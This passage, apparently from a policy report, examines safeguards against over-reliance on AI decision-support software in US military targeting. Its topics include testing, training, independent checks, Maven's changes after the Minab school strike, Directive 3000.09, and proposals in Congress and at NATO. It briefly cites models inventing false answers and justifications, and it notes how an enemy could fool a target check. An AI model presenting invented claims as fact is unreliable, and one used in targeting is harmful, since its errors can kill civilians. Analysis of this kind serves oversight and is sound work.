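| Limits on use | Mistakes in untested conditions | International declaration | GenAI.mil handles only unclassified material | Indirect |
| Better displays | Acting on old or weak information | US rules for weapons | Maven reportedly flags inconsistencies | Mixed |
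| Training and certification | Over-reliance and under-reliance | International declaration | AI lessons at West Point | Weak |
| Second checks | Errors the first reviewer accepts | US targeting procedures, partly optional | US review teams cut before the 2026 war | Depends on independence |
| Labels on AI-produced intelligence | Relying on AI without knowing it | Little is public | Unclear | Weak |
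| Incident reports | Repeated errors | Researchers' proposals | Unclear | Indirect |

### Testing before and after fielding

Testers first run a system on cases with known answers, which can keep a poor system out of a headquarters. Once a system is in service, they keep checking samples of its output, which can show whether it has become worse.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a framework to assess and oversee AI models. LawAI, a US research institute, lists this among the act's most important AI provisions. The act also requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The framework will take time, and in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for more money for testing in the meantime.

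Language models are harder to test than older software because they do many tasks and change often. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, models invented an answer up to 94 per cent of the time. These were not military questions, and a model that works from checked documents should do better. But a staff officer who mistypes the name of an enemy brigade is asking about something that doesn't exist, so a military test should include such questions.

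An officer also needs to know how a system's accuracy changes with weather, camouflage and the type of object, which a single figure does not show. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

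Checks on a system in service can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a headquarters re-examines 50 randomly chosen recommendations a week, and an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 2 to 4 per cent. The checkers would have to review about 480 recommendations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, and this would take almost ten weeks. By then the headquarters may have switched to another model.

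### Limits on where a system may be used

A commander can restrict a system to conditions in which it has worked well. CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context staff may use a system, and prepare staff to adjust its settings as conditions and the acceptable level of risk change. For example, a commander might let a classifier nominate targets in open desert, where testers have tried it, but not in a city.

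The evidence for such limits comes mostly from tests of software in unfamiliar conditions. For example, the aircraft compressor model described earlier was far less accurate on a compressor very different from those it was trained on. A rule against using the model on such a compressor would have prevented the error but left maintainers without a forecast.

US law leaves most of these choices to the Pentagon. It holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process AI may be used, according to ABC 17 News. Suppliers can also set limits, but these may not address over-reliance. Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude would not have stopped an officer from asking it to rank targets and accepting its ranking.

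Limits on use are easiest to enforce on software with one job. A scheduling program can only draw up schedules, while a chatbot accepts any question, including one about the cargo of a Chinese ship. For chatbots, it might be more practical to limit how staff use the answers. For instance, analysts could use a chatbot to find documents, but their reports would cite only the documents themselves.

### Displays that help people check

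Developers can show the source, date and confidence of each piece of information next to the recommendation that depends on it. This addresses errors of commission that come from old or weak evidence. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's investigation, reviewers had high confidence in the site's military classification at every stage. They might have looked again if the database had recorded when someone last confirmed the building's use and their screens had shown that date.

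Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system in which each target comes with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. They also want developers to preserve the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Investigators could use this record after a mistake, but it is less dependable as a guide for an officer making a decision, because models can make up justifications.

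More information doesn't always help people judge when to rely on a model. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations and separate verdicts made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

In another design, users give their own judgement before seeing the machine's. An analyst who saw painted walls and a football pitch, without the words "Revolutionary Guard facility", might well have called the building in Minab a school. If each such judgement took five minutes, ten analysts could cover 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. But the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues made their own estimates first and still sometimes gave up correct ones for wrong advice. A hurried analyst may also stick with a wrong first answer when the software is right.

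### Training and certification

CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role, and that armed forces regularly certify whole units that use decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend training commanders, who rely on the output without operating the software. Good training should reduce both over-reliance and algorithm aversion, because it teaches people which outputs to trust.

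There is only weak evidence that current training teaches people when to rely on AI advice. Wrong advice misled doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course, and the West Point study did not show that education made cadets harder to mislead. Completing a course would therefore be poor evidence that an operator knows when to rely on a system. Armed forces could instead test operators with a mix of right and wrong recommendations, and count how many wrong ones they catch and how many right ones they reject.

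Such an examination needs many cases. Suppose it contains ten wrong recommendations and operators must catch at least seven. An operator who normally catches half of them has a 17 per cent chance of passing, and one who normally catches 80 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of failing. With 30 wrong recommendations and a pass mark of 20, those chances fall to about 5 and 3 per cent. The examination also needs enough correct recommendations to identify operators who pass by rejecting nearly everything.

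Operators would have to retake the examination after major updates. CSET suggests that units share their performance figures with data scientists and testers, who could use them to decide when another examination is due.

### Independent second checks

A second reviewer can catch an error that the first one accepted, but only with a separate basis for judging it. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of spotting that a target is civilian. If their judgements are independent, at least one will spot it 97 per cent of the time. If all five read the same wrong record and have no reason to doubt it, the other four add almost nothing to the first review.

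The second situation resembles Minab. The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders all helped review the target. They worked from the same classification. Just Security reports that Central Command officers prepared the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking it against current images or intelligence.

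US procedures include an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a report in which a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

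Specialists in civilian harm provide another check because they look for signs of civilian life rather than of the enemy. The Pentagon had reduced this safeguard before the war. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that he had removed such specialists from the teams that develop targets, closed the civilian harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and cut the relevant staff at the combatant commands by more than 90 per cent. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the reversal has contributed to more civilian casualties. That is plausible, but a large war also raises casualties, and a comparison would have to separate the two effects.

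### Labels and incident reports

The officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the report's central claim. They could have learned this from a label. Labelling would address a form of over-reliance that training can't, where people depend on AI without realising it.

A label that says only "produced with AI" may have little effect. Cadets at West Point followed advice about equally often whether it supposedly came from a person or an algorithm. If most reports carried the label, readers would soon ignore it, and those who didn't might reject sound work. Marking individual claims and citing the document behind each one would be more useful. An official could then see, for example, that a claim about a ship's cargo had no source except a chatbot.

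Incident reports help a force avoid repeating mistakes. CSET proposes that units appoint a Responsible AI Officer to record flaws in the software and errors by its users, much as the services already record accidents. Sharing these reports between units matters because serious errors are rare. If one occurs in every 2,000 recommendations and a unit handles 500 a month, that unit will see about three a year. If ten such units share their reports, each can learn from about 30.

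A record of an error is useful only if it reaches someone who can correct the error, and the analyst's note about the Minab school apparently never did. Units also need to report near misses. The false claim about the Chinese ship harmed nobody, so without a report other units might have learned nothing from it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy in Focus, objects that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

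### What changed in Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Planners now use more publicly available information, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

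Official statements are much more general. According to The Straits Times, Admiral Cooper testified that the command was improving its efforts to reduce civilian harm, and the command held a symposium on the subject in October. These statements support the claim that the command is working on the problem, but they don't confirm the reported software changes. The press accounts give no figures for how many wrong targets the new checks catch.

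The main improvement may be to have software compare old and new satellite images before people review a target, so that the comparison doesn't depend on someone noticing something odd. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes the usual practice, based on what former military leaders told him. People reviewed targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could ask for a software comparison if something looked odd. A reviewer who had only old images would have seen nothing odd and would not have asked for one.

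Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites. The software correctly flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, the same false-alarm rate as the weaker gearbox model. Analysts then have about 58 flags to examine, most of them false. At half an hour each, that takes 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 targets.

Staff who assume that an unflagged target is safe may miss errors they would once have caught. If a target list mistakenly includes 10 civilian sites and reviewers would find 5 unaided, checking only the flags from software that finds 8 reduces the number missed from five to two. Software that finds only 4 would increase it to six.

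A renewed check works by finding a conflict between the record and newer evidence. There was plenty of such evidence at Minab, including satellite images, the school's website and a list of Iranian businesses in which the school appeared. The check will miss families who moved into a fuel depot the night before, or a clinic in a building that looks the same from above. It also fails if the newer image is actually years old, or if the second source copied the first. An enemy who knows how the check works could paint a football pitch beside a missile store to make the site look civilian.

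Maven also can't correct the official databases it draws from. The Decoder reports that the main one, which dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule. Unless someone corrects the entry itself, another headquarters that uses the database without Maven's new checks will still see the old classification.

### Directive 3000.09 and the gap in its scope

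The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and realistic testing against an enemy that adapts.

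These kinds of safeguard would also suit decision support, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not extend to it. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and excludes systems that are not weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may point out possible targets to its operator, so software built into a missile launcher can be covered. Software at a headquarters can do much the same job without being part of any weapon, by recommending a target to an officer who then orders a strike.

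The law of armed conflict applies whatever software a staff uses, and the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover decision support. But neither specifies how thoroughly to test a system that recommends targets, or what its users must be able to see. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add oversight of decision support to the directive. They want one named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, careful human review at each stage of targeting, and a compulsory legal review of the software.

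A headquarters required to review targets carefully would still need enough reviewers. With too few, it could formally comply while spending very little time on each target.

### The January 2026 strategy

In the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, published in January 2026, Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions. The strategy affects testing by creating a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by law, and by requiring the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

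Kane and Chaudhry think that removing many outdated rules was long overdue, but they criticize the Pentagon for not building up its capacity to evaluate models at the same pace. In May it increased the number of companies cleared to supply models for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each releases a new version every two months, the Pentagon will have 48 versions to assess in a year, almost one a week.

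How much testing fits into 30 days depends on what the testers want to know. They can run thousands of questions through a model in a day and compare the answers with a key. Learning how officers will use the model takes longer, because testers have to recruit officers, train them on the new model and have them work through the many cases that an experiment on reliance needs.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 reinforced the 30-day goal and made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum neither named an office to provide that assurance nor directed funding for it. They add that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not announced their status.

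### Proposals in Congress

Congress has considered closing the gap in Directive 3000.09. A House draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would specifically cover software for planning operations, developing targets and choosing weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's contents list shows that the same draft has a section on deploying new models rapidly, so its supporters evidently think controls and rapid deployment are compatible.

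The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own provisions in June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes them as stressing human judgement and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to make the most of the technology. Individual senators also introduced bills that month, including the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

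The House narrowly passed its version of the defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a final text in the autumn, so both versions were still proposals.

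If Congress puts testing requirements into law, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive them, but the wording will matter. One House provision would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, so the deadline would not start running while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

### British, NATO and international commitments

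Britain's rules cover decision support more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to AI across defence, not only in weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the risks of AI systems throughout their life. Tests of British staffs would be needed to show whether the rules lead them to rely on software more appropriately.

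In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven, so it now has to apply these principles to a system that can recommend targets. The reliability principle doesn't specify what error rate is acceptable or when an officer in a NATO headquarters should stop using the software.

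The most direct international commitment on over-reliance is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, which explicitly covers decision support, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". States should also give each system well-defined uses and test it throughout its life.

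But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it sets no standard for the training. A state could comply with a one-hour lecture or a yearly examination that contains planted errors. The clause also mentions only automation bias, so training that taught staff only to distrust machines might satisfy it and still leave them prone to rejecting good advice.

The long-running United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern lethal autonomous weapons. The General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in December 2024, when it asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views. The ICRC's call for human judgement and enough time to deliberate, described earlier, was part of that exchange. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but this process covers software that advises people, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out.

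### Do safeguards help a rival?

The main objection to safeguards is that a less cautious enemy could adopt better tools first. A force that spends six months testing a model may have to fight an army that already has a newer one. Delay can also lead to deaths when a tool protects people, as with the faster warnings to aircrews over Iran.

Kane and Chaudhry reply that troops learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and bypass it, much as the sailors on the USS Mason did with their first maintenance prompts. Fielding a tool sooner helps little if officers ignore it. Suppose a headquarters could use a new tool for 365 days, or test it for 60 days and use it for 305. Even if testing has no other benefit, it makes up for the 60 days of lost use when it raises the share of officers who use the tool by a fifth, for example from 50 to 60 per cent.

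This reply is weaker for a tool that officers would trust anyway. If 90 per cent of them would use it untested, testing can't raise that share by a fifth, so the case for delay has to depend on the mistakes that testing prevents. Mistakes by software that assigns radio frequencies usually do little harm and are easy to correct, but a single mistake by software that recommends targets can kill more than 150 people. It therefore makes sense to field the frequency software quickly and test the targeting software for longer.

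*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when US forces introduced early AI tools in Somalia, and found no evidence that the tools had reduced it. The early record therefore does not support an argument that supporters of rapid adoption might make, that targeting software reduces civilian harm and so delaying it would also kill people. The increase doesn't prove that AI was to blame, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time. To find out, a force could run the software alongside its existing targeting process for some weeks, without acting on its recommendations, and compare which of the two puts more civilian sites on the target list.
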